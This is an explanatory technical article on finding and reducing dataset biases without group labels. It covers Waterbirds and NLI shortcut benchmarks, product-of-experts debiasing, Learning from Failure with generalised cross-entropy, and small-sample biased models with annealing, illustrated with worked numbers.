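# Finding dataset biases without human labels, from classifiers to generative language models

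## Dataset bias and what it takes to find it without labels

A dataset bias is a correlation between a feature of the examples and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. The feature is called a spurious feature. Some dataset biases are social stereotypes, such as a link between gender and hair colour in a collection of portraits. Many involve features with no social content, such as the scenery behind an animal or a single word in a sentence. A machine-learning model that relies on a spurious feature can score well on test data that resembles the training data but fail on data where the correlation is absent.

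People can search for spurious features by hand, but they have to guess what to look for. One family of methods tries to avoid this guesswork by training a second model, the biased auxiliary model, to rely on the bias. These methods then use the auxiliary model's successes and failures to guide the training of the main model, the one people use. Researchers developed these methods for classifiers and have since tried to adapt them to instruction-tuned language models, which write free text.

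### Two examples

The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so a classifier could ignore the bird and still be right on 95% of the training images. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way, by minimising the average loss over all examples (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). It classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

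The other example comes from natural language inference, where a model has to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. A model should need the premise to do this. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. On the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), it reached 69.0% accuracy, against 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On MNLI, a successor with text from more genres, it reached 55.5% against 35.5%. It clearly beat the most common answer on six of ten datasets.

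SNLI's bias comes from how people made the data. Crowd workers read a premise, taken from a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Captions mostly describe somebody doing something, so a quick way to contradict one is to write that the person is asleep or that nobody is there. In the hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" and 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions. A hypothesis-only baseline is an easy way to check for such bias. A high score means that the hypotheses contain clues to some of the labels, but it doesn't identify those clues.

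### What an average hides

Suppose we have a hypothetical collection of 1,000 bird photographs, some with the background removed, and a classifier that relies heavily on the background.

| Group | Kind of example | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | bias-aligned | 440 | 440 | 100% |
| Landbird on land | bias-aligned | 440 | 440 | 100% |
| Waterbird, no background | bias-neutral | 40 | 32 | 80% |
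| Landbird, no background | bias-neutral | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Landbird on water | bias-conflicting | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Waterbird on land | bias-conflicting | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| All | | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

An example is bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the spurious feature would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule would classify it incorrectly. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Learning from Failure*. A bias-neutral example contains no spurious feature. Waterbirds has no such examples, because every bird appears against a background and the background is the spurious feature. Text datasets have many, since most hypotheses contain neither "sleep" nor "nobody".

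A group label is a human annotation that says which spurious feature an example contains. The group label and the class together determine the example's row in the table. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy in any row, here 10%. The failure barely lowers the average because only 40 of the 1,000 photographs conflict with the bias. Even if the classifier got all 40 wrong, its average accuracy would still be 94.4%. Real cases are similar. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

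Group labels make a direct remedy possible. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss, the method that Sagawa's team studied, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $\ell$ the loss and $\hat P_g$ the training examples of group $g$. With default settings, group DRO changed the results less than one might expect, because large networks fit nearly every training example in every group and left little loss to redistribute. On one dataset of faces, group DRO and ordinary training both ended at 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. The group labels helped once a strong penalty on large weights kept the network from memorising the data. Under that penalty, worst-group accuracy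 on Waterbirds was 84.6% with group DRO and 21.3% with ordinary training.

The background labels in Waterbirds required no annotation because the researchers chose the backgrounds themselves. Nam and colleagues point out that in datasets not built to study bias, annotators must go through the examples by hand and already understand the bias they are labeling.

### The usual test beds

Researchers working on label-free methods reuse a handful of datasets, two of which are synthetic. Colored MNIST pairs each handwritten digit, from 0 to 9, with a colour. In the version that Nam and colleagues built, between 95% and 99.5% of the training images have the colour paired with their digit. Corrupted CIFAR-10 similarly pairs each of ten classes of small object photographs with a type of image damage, such as fog, snow or pixelation.

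Waterbirds consists of composites of real photographs, and only 56 of its 4,795 training examples show waterbirds on land. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Of the 162,770 training portraits, 1,387 show blond men.

For text, the common practice is to train on an ordinary dataset and test on a challenge set, a test set built so that relying on a known bias gives wrong answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set for MNLI generated from templates. HANS tests whether a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made from the premise's words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that only compares vocabulary will answer that it does. MNLI encourages this assumption, with 2,158 training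 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was then the state of the art. All four were nearly always right on HANS examples where word overlap gives the correct answer, but they mostly scored below 10% where it gives the wrong one. Guessing would have scored 50%.

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains some 400,000 pairs of questions, labeled by whether they are paraphrases. Roughly 1,000 pairs are made of exactly the same words, and 80% of these are paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a challenge set for this bias by swapping words, so that "flights from New York to Florida" becomes "flights from Florida to New York". BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so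 a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score almost as high as BERT did.

### When a researcher names the bias

Before anyone tried to find biases automatically, researchers modelled the ones they already knew about. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first build a bias-only model, a simple predictor that can use only the suspect feature. For HANS, this was a linear classifier with five measures of word overlap between the two sentences. They then train the main model together with this predictor, and use the main model alone at test time.

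The basic way to combine the two is a product of experts. Let $p$ be the main model's probabilities over the possible answers and $b$ those of the biased model. The combined prediction is

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

In other words, $\hat p$ is the product of the two probabilities for each answer, rescaled to sum to one. Training minimises $-\log \hat p_y$, where $y$ is the right answer, and updates only the main model. If $z_j$ is the main model's raw score for answer $j$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_j$ is $\hat p_j - 1$ for the right answer and $\hat p_j$ for every other answer. The push towards the right answer therefore has size $1 - \hat p_y$, which shrinks as the biased model gives that answer more probability.

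Take a task with three possible answers and a main model that has learned nothing yet, so that it gives each answer one third. In ordinary training every example pushes up the score of its right answer with a force of 0.67. In the product of experts the force depends on the biased model:

| Example | Biased model's probability for the right answer | Push in ordinary training | Push in the product of experts |
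|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Bias-neutral | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Bias-conflicting | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The bias-aligned examples, from which the main model would have learned the spurious feature, now contribute less than a sixth of the gradient they did before. Copying the biased model also increases the loss on bias-conflicting examples. If the main model assigns the same probabilities as the biased model, 0.90 to one answer and 0.05 to each of the others, the product gives the right answer on a bias-conflicting example a probability of 0.003. The loss is then 5.8, compared with 3.0 for the biased model alone.

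Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication with Bayes' rule. Split an example $x$ into its biased part $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$, and assume that the two are independent once the label $c$ is fixed. Then

$$p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c \mid x^{b})}{p(c)}$$

The biased model supplies $p(c \mid x^{b})$, and the main model supplies $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, the prediction free of the bias. In practice, the paper ignores $p(c)$. The independence assumption is often false, so the paper tests what happens when it fails by adding two tokens to MNLI hypotheses, a marker that usually gave away the label and another that indicated whether the marker was reliable. The main model learned to cancel out the biased model wherever the marker was unreliable. On those examples it assigned the answer indicated by the marker an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased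 model would have assigned it a third. Letting the main model learn how much weight to put on $\log b$ for each example removed most of this overcorrection and raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%, with 78.9% as the ceiling.

A simpler alternative is to weight each training example by $1 - b_y$, so that examples the biased model gets right count for little. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% with ordinary training to 67.9% with the product of experts and 69.2% with reweighting, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by about a point. Results varied considerably between runs, so the small difference between the two methods means little. Both methods leave the main model less to learn from, because the examples that the biased model solves scarcely count. Clark's team acknowledges this drawback for the product.

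The larger limitation is that someone must already know what the bias is. A model of word overlap doesn't correct for a bias linked to the word "Nobody". The paper leaves the automatic detection of dataset bias to future work.

### The label-free scheme

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) keeps the product of experts but does not specify which bias the auxiliary model should learn. That model is a weak learner trained in the ordinary way on the ordinary inputs. It is then frozen while the main model trains in combination with it.

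Most label-free methods make a model biased, use its behaviour to identify which examples or features it relies on, and then train the main model differently. For the biased model, *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists models with little capacity, models trained briefly on a small subset of the data, and classifiers attached to the middle layers of a network. *Learning from Failure* instead exaggerates what a network learns first. Label-free methods usually treat a high loss under the biased model as a sign that an example conflicts with the bias. They can then train the main model using a product of experts or by giving the high-loss examples more weight.

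Each step replaces human knowledge with an assumption. Training a biased auxiliary model without naming the bias only works if the spurious feature is easier to learn than the task. Otherwise the auxiliary model also learns the task, and the main model learns to avoid useful features along with the spurious ones. The training data must also contain some bias-conflicting examples. If every waterbird stood on water, no pattern of errors could separate the bird from the background.

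Treating errors as conflicts with the bias is the least reliable step, since a model can also fail on an example because it is difficult or mislabeled. In Waterbirds, about 240 training photographs conflict with the bias. If the auxiliary model also fails on 240 others where the bird is small or half hidden, half of the examples it flags are unrelated to the background. Han and colleagues found that correct predictions can also cause problems. When the biased model predicts a large share of the data correctly and with confidence, the main model may see too little of some classes to learn them properly, and its accuracy on ordinary test data drops.

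### Discovery and mitigation

Discovery means saying what the bias is, for example that a classifier relies on water in the background. Mitigation means reducing the main model's reliance on it. Many label-free methods only mitigate bias. They produce a main model that should be more robust, and perhaps a weight for each training example, but no description of the bias that a person could check. Nam and colleagues suggest that people could inspect the examples a biased model finds hard to discover biases nobody had thought of. They also concede that it can be difficult to assess how much their method has reduced the risk if the bias hasn't been identified.

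A description matters because whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the task is supposed to measure, which can't be determined from a loss value. Poliak and colleagues found strong hypothesis-only baselines in multiple datasets, including one with questions about the participants in an event. Without the premise, the classifier got 86.6% right, compared with 65.4% for always guessing the most common answer, partly by using the fact that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. For many purposes, we would want a model to keep this knowledge about the world, but a method that down-weights whatever an auxiliary model predicts easily will treat it the same way as a spurious cue like the word "Nobody".

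The evidence that mitigation works also depends on people having already found the bias. Worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the test data, and researchers could build a challenge set such as HANS only after working out which shortcut to test. Even if a method uses no group labels in training, its published score may measure performance on a bias that the researchers already knew about or, in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, introduced themselves.

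## Learning from Failure: exaggerating what an image classifier learns first

Training a biased auxiliary model without naming the bias requires some reason to expect that the model will learn the bias and not the task. Nam and colleagues found that image classifiers tend to learn a bias before the task when the bias is easier to learn. Their method, Learning from Failure (LfF), exaggerates this tendency in the auxiliary model and trains the main model mostly on the examples the auxiliary model gets wrong. Several later methods for images keep this design and change one part of it.

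### When a bias does harm

Nam and colleagues trained a network to read the digits in Colored MNIST, with 99% of the training images bias-aligned. They tested it on images in which every digit appears equally often in every colour, so a classifier that used only colour would score 10%. The network scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on data with no link between digit and colour. They then trained a network to name the colour instead, with the digit as the spurious feature. The correlation was just as strong, but the network scored 99.97%, compared with 100% after unbiased training. Results on Corrupted CIFAR-10 were similar. The bias cut accuracy from 80.0% to 22.7% when the task was to recognise the object, but only from 99.6% to 98.3% when the task was to recognise the type of image corruption.

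"Learning from Failure" calls a bias malignant if it lowers accuracy on an unbiased test set, and benign if it doesn't. It argues that a bias becomes malignant when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. If colour matches the digit in 99% of the training images, a network that can tell the colours apart already has a low loss on those images, so training does little to make it learn the digits' shapes.

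The loss curves support this. Under a malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly drops to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rises at first and starts to fall only once the other loss is close to zero. Under a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable. A high loss early in training therefore suggests that an example conflicts with the bias, but only if the bias is malignant. Nam's team compares this learning order to an earlier finding that networks fit regular patterns before they memorise examples with random labels.

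It is hard to say which features are "easier to learn" without looking at what the classifier ends up learning. Nam and colleagues varied the difficulty directly. Making the colours in Colored MNIST more distinct barely changed the accuracy of ordinary training, which went from 51.0% to 50.3%. Making the damage in Corrupted CIFAR-10 more severe lowered it from 35.4% to 22.7%, but severe damage also makes the object harder to see. In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) also assume that spurious features are easier to learn, but note that the relevance of this assumption to real-world data is disputed. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) describes a method that still relies on it. The method trains a simple classifier on the biased data and looks for spurious features among the visual concepts in the images it classifies most confidently.

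### How the auxiliary model becomes more biased

An auxiliary model trained in the ordinary way would eventually learn some of the task as well. To prevent this, LfF trains it with generalised cross-entropy (GCE), a loss that other researchers had designed for data with unreliable labels. If $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, the loss is

$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

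As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y$. The effect of a larger $q$ shows in the gradient with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta} = -p_y^{\,q-1}\,\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial\theta} = p_y^{\,q}\left(-\frac{1}{p_y}\,\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial\theta}\right) = p_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

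Each example contributes its ordinary gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Nam and colleagues set $q$ to 0.7, the value used in the paper that introduced the loss. An example with a $p_y$ of 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one with a $p_y$ of 0.1 keeps 20%. At the start of training, all the probabilities are similar, so the factor affects all examples about equally. As soon as the network starts to learn the colours, the aligned examples gain probability and the conflicting ones lose influence.

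The factor matters most late in training. In ordinary training, an example pushes up the score of its right answer with a force of $1-p_y$, so a well-fitted example hardly pushes at all. Take 100 images, of which 99 are bias-aligned and one conflicts with the bias:

| Stage | Probability of the right answer, aligned | Probability of the right answer, conflicting | Conflicting image's share of the push, ordinary training | Same share, GCE |
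|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 | 0.10 | 8% | 2% |
| Later | 0.99 | 0.01 | 50% | 4% |

By the later stage of ordinary training, the one conflicting image contributes as much to the gradient as the other 99 combined, which would explain why the loss on conflicting examples starts to fall then. GCE keeps that image's share of the gradient small but never reduces it to zero.

### How the main model uses the failures

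The main model trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example's loss is multiplied by a weight, which Nam and colleagues call the relative difficulty score:

$$W = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}} + \mathrm{CE}_{\text{main}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}}$ is the auxiliary model's cross-entropy loss on the example and $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{main}}$ is the main model's. Suppose that, on a bias-aligned image, the auxiliary model gives the right digit a probability of 0.95 and the main model gives it 0.60. The losses are 0.05 and 0.51, and the weight is 0.09. On a conflicting image, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.30, the losses are 3.91 and 1.20, and the weight is 0.76, about eight times as large.

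LfF trains the two networks together from the first step. For each batch, it updates the auxiliary model with the GCE loss, computes the weights, and then updates the main model with the weighted loss. The untrained networks have roughly equal losses, so every weight starts near 0.5, and the weights separate as the auxiliary model becomes biased. To keep the weights from fluctuating sharply, LfF computes them from a moving average of each example's losses. The main model does not affect the auxiliary model's training, and only the main model is used afterwards.

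How well this works depends on how confident the auxiliary model is. If 1% of the images conflict with the bias and have a weight of 0.76, and the 99% that align with it have a weight of 0.09, the conflicting images make up only 8% of the total weight. If the auxiliary model's probability on the aligned images rises from 0.95 to 0.999, their weight falls to 0.002 and the conflicting images make up 80% of the total.

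### Results

Nam and colleagues compared LfF with ordinary training and with group DRO, which had access to the group labels. The table gives accuracy on test sets where the spurious feature says nothing about the class:

| Conflicting share of training images | Colored MNIST: ordinary | LfF | Group DRO | Corrupted CIFAR-10: ordinary | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
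| 2% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 30.2% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

LfF did best in every row without using any group labels. The comparison slightly favors LfF, because group DRO optimizes performance on the worst group rather than the average reported here. Hwang and colleagues replicated the Colored MNIST results, measuring 63.9% accuracy for LfF with 0.5% conflicting images.

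The gain depends on the exaggeration. When Nam and colleagues trained the auxiliary model with ordinary cross-entropy, the main model's accuracy on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images was 49.9%, no better than ordinary training. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it was 25.2%, compared with 41.4% for the full method. The training curves show that an ordinary network learned part of the task, since it classified all the aligned digits correctly and about half of the conflicting ones. The network trained with GCE also got every aligned digit right but was close to guessing on the conflicting ones. The full method's main model reached about 80% on both kinds, so it lost some accuracy on the aligned images.

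"Learning from Failure" also tested a version that kept the auxiliary model but replaced the weight with the combination rule from RUBi, an earlier method that uses a biased model's output to mask the main model's predictions. Accuracy on Colored MNIST was 52.4% with this rule and 74.0% with the weight. The paper concluded that reweighting examples generally works better than altering predictions, though the test did not include a product of experts.

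In the CelebA experiments, the spurious feature is gender, whose correlation with the labels occurs naturally in the dataset. When the task was to recognise hair colour, average accuracy across the four combinations of hair colour and gender rose from 70.3% with ordinary training to 84.2% with LfF, close to group DRO's 85.4%. On the combinations that conflict with the bias, it rose from 52.5% to 81.2%. The gains were smaller when the task was to recognise heavy makeup, where accuracy on the conflicting combinations rose from 33.8% to 45.5%, below group DRO's 50.2%.

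Nam and colleagues also built Biased Action Recognition (BAR), a dataset of photographs showing six actions, each tied to a typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall or fishing by the water. Crowd workers sorted the images. The 1,941 photographs that showed an action in its typical place went into the training set, and 654 that didn't went into the test set. LfF raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%, which is odd because the training set should contain almost no conflicting examples for the method to find. Nam's team attributes the gain to the extra weight LfF gives relatively hard images. If so, LfF can help for reasons that have little to do with identifying conflicts.

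### Keeping conflicting examples out of the auxiliary model

The auxiliary model trains on the whole dataset, including the examples it is supposed to fail on. In the earlier example, a conflicting image had a weight of 0.76 because the auxiliary model gave the correct label a probability of 0.02. If the model memorises the image and that probability rises to 0.60, the weight drops to 0.30. One response is to stop training the auxiliary model early, but choosing when to stop usually requires group labels. Two other lines of work change the data it trains on.

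Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, measured how much damage these examples do. They used three datasets in which 1% of the training images conflict with the bias. Besides Colored MNIST, these were BFFHQ, portraits in which the task is to judge age and the spurious feature is gender, and Dogs & Cats, in which the spurious feature is the colour of the fur. They removed some of the images from the auxiliary model's training data, trained it with ordinary cross-entropy, and left the main model's data unchanged. The main model's accuracy on unbiased test sets was:

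| Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

Removing 80% of the conflicting images, less than 1% of the data, added 17 to 26 percentage points. But the auxiliary model needs many aligned images to learn the bias, so a filter that removes too many of them loses most of the gain.

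The experiment required knowing which images conflict with the bias. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues train five preliminary models with GCE for 1,000 steps each, a small addition to the 50,000 steps of the main training. They discard an image if at least three of the models give the right answer a probability below 0.99. They use several models because a bias such as gender consists of several visual cues, and networks that started from different random weights relied on different cues, such as the lips or the hairstyle. On Dogs & Cats, using five preliminary models instead of one reduced the standard deviation of the results between runs from 6.6 points to 1.1.

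With 1% conflicting images, the filter raised LfF's accuracy from 76.8% to 81.2% on Colored MNIST, from 69.2% to 75.1% on BFFHQ and from 71.7% to 81.5% on Dogs & Cats. It added only about three points on a version of BAR with 1% conflicting images, where more than half of those images got past the filter, compared with 1.4% on Colored MNIST. All these accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because Lee's team reports each run's best score on the test set, and picking that point in training requires unbiased test data. When the bias in BFFHQ was weaker, with 5% conflicting images, LfF without the filter scored 79.8%, three points below ordinary training.

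Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, go further and train the auxiliary model only on synthetic images. They first train a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures step by step, on the biased dataset with its class labels. They expect that if at least 95% of a class shares a spurious feature, the generator will mostly produce images with that feature, such as waterbirds on water. They generate 1,000 images per class, train the auxiliary model on them, and freeze it. Its losses on the real images then replace those of LfF's auxiliary model in the formula for $W$. A second variant treats the real images that the auxiliary model gets badly wrong as the conflicting group, and passes these guessed group labels to group DRO.

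On Waterbirds, the version with LfF's weight reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training, 78.0% for LfF and 91.4% for group DRO with the true labels. In BFFHQ, only 0.5% of the training images conflict with the bias. On the test images that conflict with it, the version with LfF's weight scored 70.9% and the group DRO variant scored 74.7%, compared with 63.0% for LfF. On the original BAR dataset, accuracy was 72.8%, almost ten points above LfF.

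These margins don't isolate the effect of the synthetic images. The auxiliary model in *Diffusing DeBias* is a deeper network of a different design, pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and the LfF result for BAR comes from Nam and colleagues' 2020 paper. The Waterbirds figure also depends on how strongly the class label steers the generator. At the four other strengths Ciranni and colleagues tried, worst-group accuracy was between 87.1% and 89.9%, still far above LfF but below group DRO.

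They also checked how well the auxiliary model's errors separate conflicting images from aligned ones, and report 89% accuracy on Waterbirds. Calling every image aligned would be right 95% of the time. If the 89% is plain accuracy, the method missorts about 530 of the 4,795 training photographs. Only about 240 photographs conflict with the bias, so more than half of these mistakes must be aligned photographs flagged as conflicting. The mistakes seem to do the main model little harm, since treating every auxiliary-model error as a conflict and running group DRO gave 90.3% accuracy in the worst group.

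Training the generator on the 19,200 portraits in BFFHQ took about 14 hours on a data-centre graphics card, even with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Ciranni and colleagues expect the generator to produce worse images when the dataset is very small, which would make the auxiliary model less useful. On the standard CIFAR-10 dataset, which has no planted bias, their method did not reduce accuracy, which was 83.9% with LfF's weight and 83.3% with ordinary training.

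A better auxiliary model still leaves the main model with few conflicting examples to learn from. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, argue that weighting a few images heavily risks overfitting to them. Other methods therefore create new images. Hwang and colleagues blend pairs of images that an auxiliary model considers similar despite their different classes, or dissimilar despite their shared class. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% conflicting images, this gave 38.1% accuracy, compared with 29.4% for LfF. Seo and colleagues use no auxiliary model. They have a vision-language model list what each image contains, pick the keyword most informative about each class, and have an image editor change that attribute. In BFFHQ, the keyword for the class "young" was "woman". Unlike LfF, their method produces a name for the bias that a person can check, and they report that it works even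 when every training image is bias-aligned.

### LfF beside newer methods

LfF remains a common point of comparison. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the paper's own method, Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE). After ordinary training, BISE switches off the neurons or filters that carry the bias, without changing the remaining weights. Its main results use group labels, so they are better evidence of how much LfF could be improved upon than of which label-free method is best.

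On BiasedMNIST, where the colour is in the background behind the digit, the results depended on how many training images conflicted with the bias. With 1% conflicting images, LfF scored 95.1%, BISE 96.1% and ordinary training 88.9%. With 0.3%, LfF scored 63.7%, slightly below the 66.1% of ordinary training, while BISE still reached 90.8%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images, LfF scored 33.1%. BISE scored 23.1%, less than ordinary training, but training its reduced network further raised this to 42.4%.

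De Moura Matos and colleagues ran one test on CelebA without group labels. They trained a copy of the network for a single pass through the data and used its predictions in place of the labels, assuming, as LfF does, that a network learns the bias first. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.5%, averaged over the three best runs. LfF reached a lower accuracy in its original paper, 84.2%, but it started from a weaker baseline and improved on it by more.

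LfF's clearest failure is on Multi-Color MNIST, where the left and right halves of the background have different colours. In the training data, the left colour matches the digit in 99% of images and the right colour in 95%. De Moura Matos and colleagues list the accuracy for each combination:

| Left colour | Right colour | Ordinary training | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 100.0% | 99.6% |
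| aligned | conflicting | 97.2% | 4.7% |
| conflicting | aligned | 30.3% | 98.6% |
| conflicting | conflicting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Average | | 58.2% | 52.0% |

Ordinary training relies mostly on the left colour. LfF removes almost all of that reliance but replaces it with reliance on the right colour, probably because the auxiliary model learns the left colour and fails on images where it is misleading. If the two colours vary independently, the right colour still matches the digit in about 95% of those images, so the main model can learn the second bias from these heavily weighted examples. When both colours are misleading, LfF does no better than ordinary training. DebiAN, a label-free method that alternates between training a model to find the classifier's current bias and training the classifier to avoid it, averaged 72.0% on the same data, but it too got only 16.0% right when both colours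 were misleading.

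## Deliberately weak models in language understanding

LfF makes its auxiliary model biased by changing the loss. Researchers working on text have mostly kept the ordinary loss and made the auxiliary model weak. They expected that a model with too little data or too few parameters to learn the task would rely on shortcuts instead. Three papers from 2020 tried this. One trains the auxiliary model on a tiny sample, another makes it very small, and the third trains a small model together with a large one.

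All three use MNLI for training and HANS as a challenge set. Word overlap gives the right answer in half of the HANS examples, so a model that relies on it alone scores about 50%.

### Training on a small sample

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, began by adding an artificial bias to the data to see when a model learns it. They added a digit representing a label to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's examples. The digit matched the correct label in 90% of these examples and a wrong label in the rest. Early in training, BERT was right on 100% of test examples with a correct digit and almost none with a misleading one, so it was relying almost entirely on the digit. By the end of training, its accuracy was 97.1% with a correct digit and 61.7% with a misleading one.

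A copy of BERT saved early in training might therefore serve as the biased model, but its predictions are too uncertain. Most had a probability of around 0.4, close to the one third expected from guessing, and such predictions hardly change what the main model learns. Utama and colleagues instead train a fresh copy of BERT on 2,000 random MNLI examples, about 0.5% of the training set, making three passes over them so that the model becomes confident. They choose the sample size and number of passes without knowledge of the bias, aiming for a model that classifies 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples correctly and gives over 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. For QQP, an easier task, 500 examples and four passes were enough. *DBR* (2025) still uses this recipe, training its biased model on 1,000 to 3,000 examples in a single pass.

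To check whether these models pick up known biases, Utama's team trained ten of them on different samples. They also built two simple classifiers, one using word overlap and one using only the hypothesis, and split MNLI's development set into the examples each classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"):

| Classifier used for the split | Small-sample models on easy examples | On hard examples |
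|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Hypothesis only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

The gap appears in both splits and varies little between samples. But a model that used only the hypothesis should do very badly on the hard examples in the second row, and these models got about half of them right. So they must also have learned something else, which could be another bias or part of the task itself.

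### Why the discount has to fade

Utama and colleagues use the small-sample model's predictions on the rest of the training set in three different losses. The first is the product of experts, and the second weights each example by $1-b_y$, where $b_y$ is the small-sample model's probability for the right answer. The third, confidence regularisation, trains the main model to match the probabilities of an ordinarily trained BERT teacher, but lowers the teacher's confidence on examples that the small-sample model solves confidently. The main model still learns from those examples but is trained to be less confident about them.

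A word-overlap model down-weights only the examples that word overlap can solve, whereas the small-sample model captures several patterns at once and so down-weights many more. If the small-sample model is right on at least 60% of the examples and confident on at least 90%, at least half of the training set gets a weight below 0.1. This leaves the main model with much less effective training data, and its accuracy on MNLI drops.

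To limit this loss, Utama and colleagues flatten the biased model's probabilities gradually as training proceeds, which they call annealing. At step $t$ of $T$, they raise each probability to a power $\alpha_t$ and rescale the results to sum to one:

$$b_j^{(t)} = \frac{b_j^{\,\alpha_t}}{\sum_k b_k^{\,\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - t\,\frac{1-a}{T}$$

The power starts at 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and falls steadily to a chosen minimum $a$. Suppose the biased model gives one answer a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. The weights $1-b_y$ then change as follows:

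| Power $\alpha_t$ | Weight if the favoured answer is right | Weight if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At zero, every example counts equally, as in ordinary training. Utama's team set $a$ to 0.8 in the main experiments. On QQP they also tried lower values, and the trade-off remained reasonable down to 0.6. When $a$ was zero, PAWS results fell back to the level of ordinary training, which suggests that a model can still pick up a shortcut at the very end of training.

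In their experiments, ordinary training gave 84.5% on MNLI and 61.5% on HANS. The table compares the small-sample model with published results for methods that knew about word overlap in advance:

| Loss | Bias known: MNLI | HANS | Small sample: MNLI | HANS | With annealing: MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 82.3% | 69.7% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% | 80.7% | 68.5% | 81.9% | 66.8% |
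| Confidence regularisation | 84.3% | 69.1% | 83.9% | 67.7% | 84.3% | 67.1% |

Models trained without specifying the bias in advance score almost as well on HANS as models trained with the bias specified. On MNLI, they score about two points lower with the first two losses, and annealing recovers about half of that difference.

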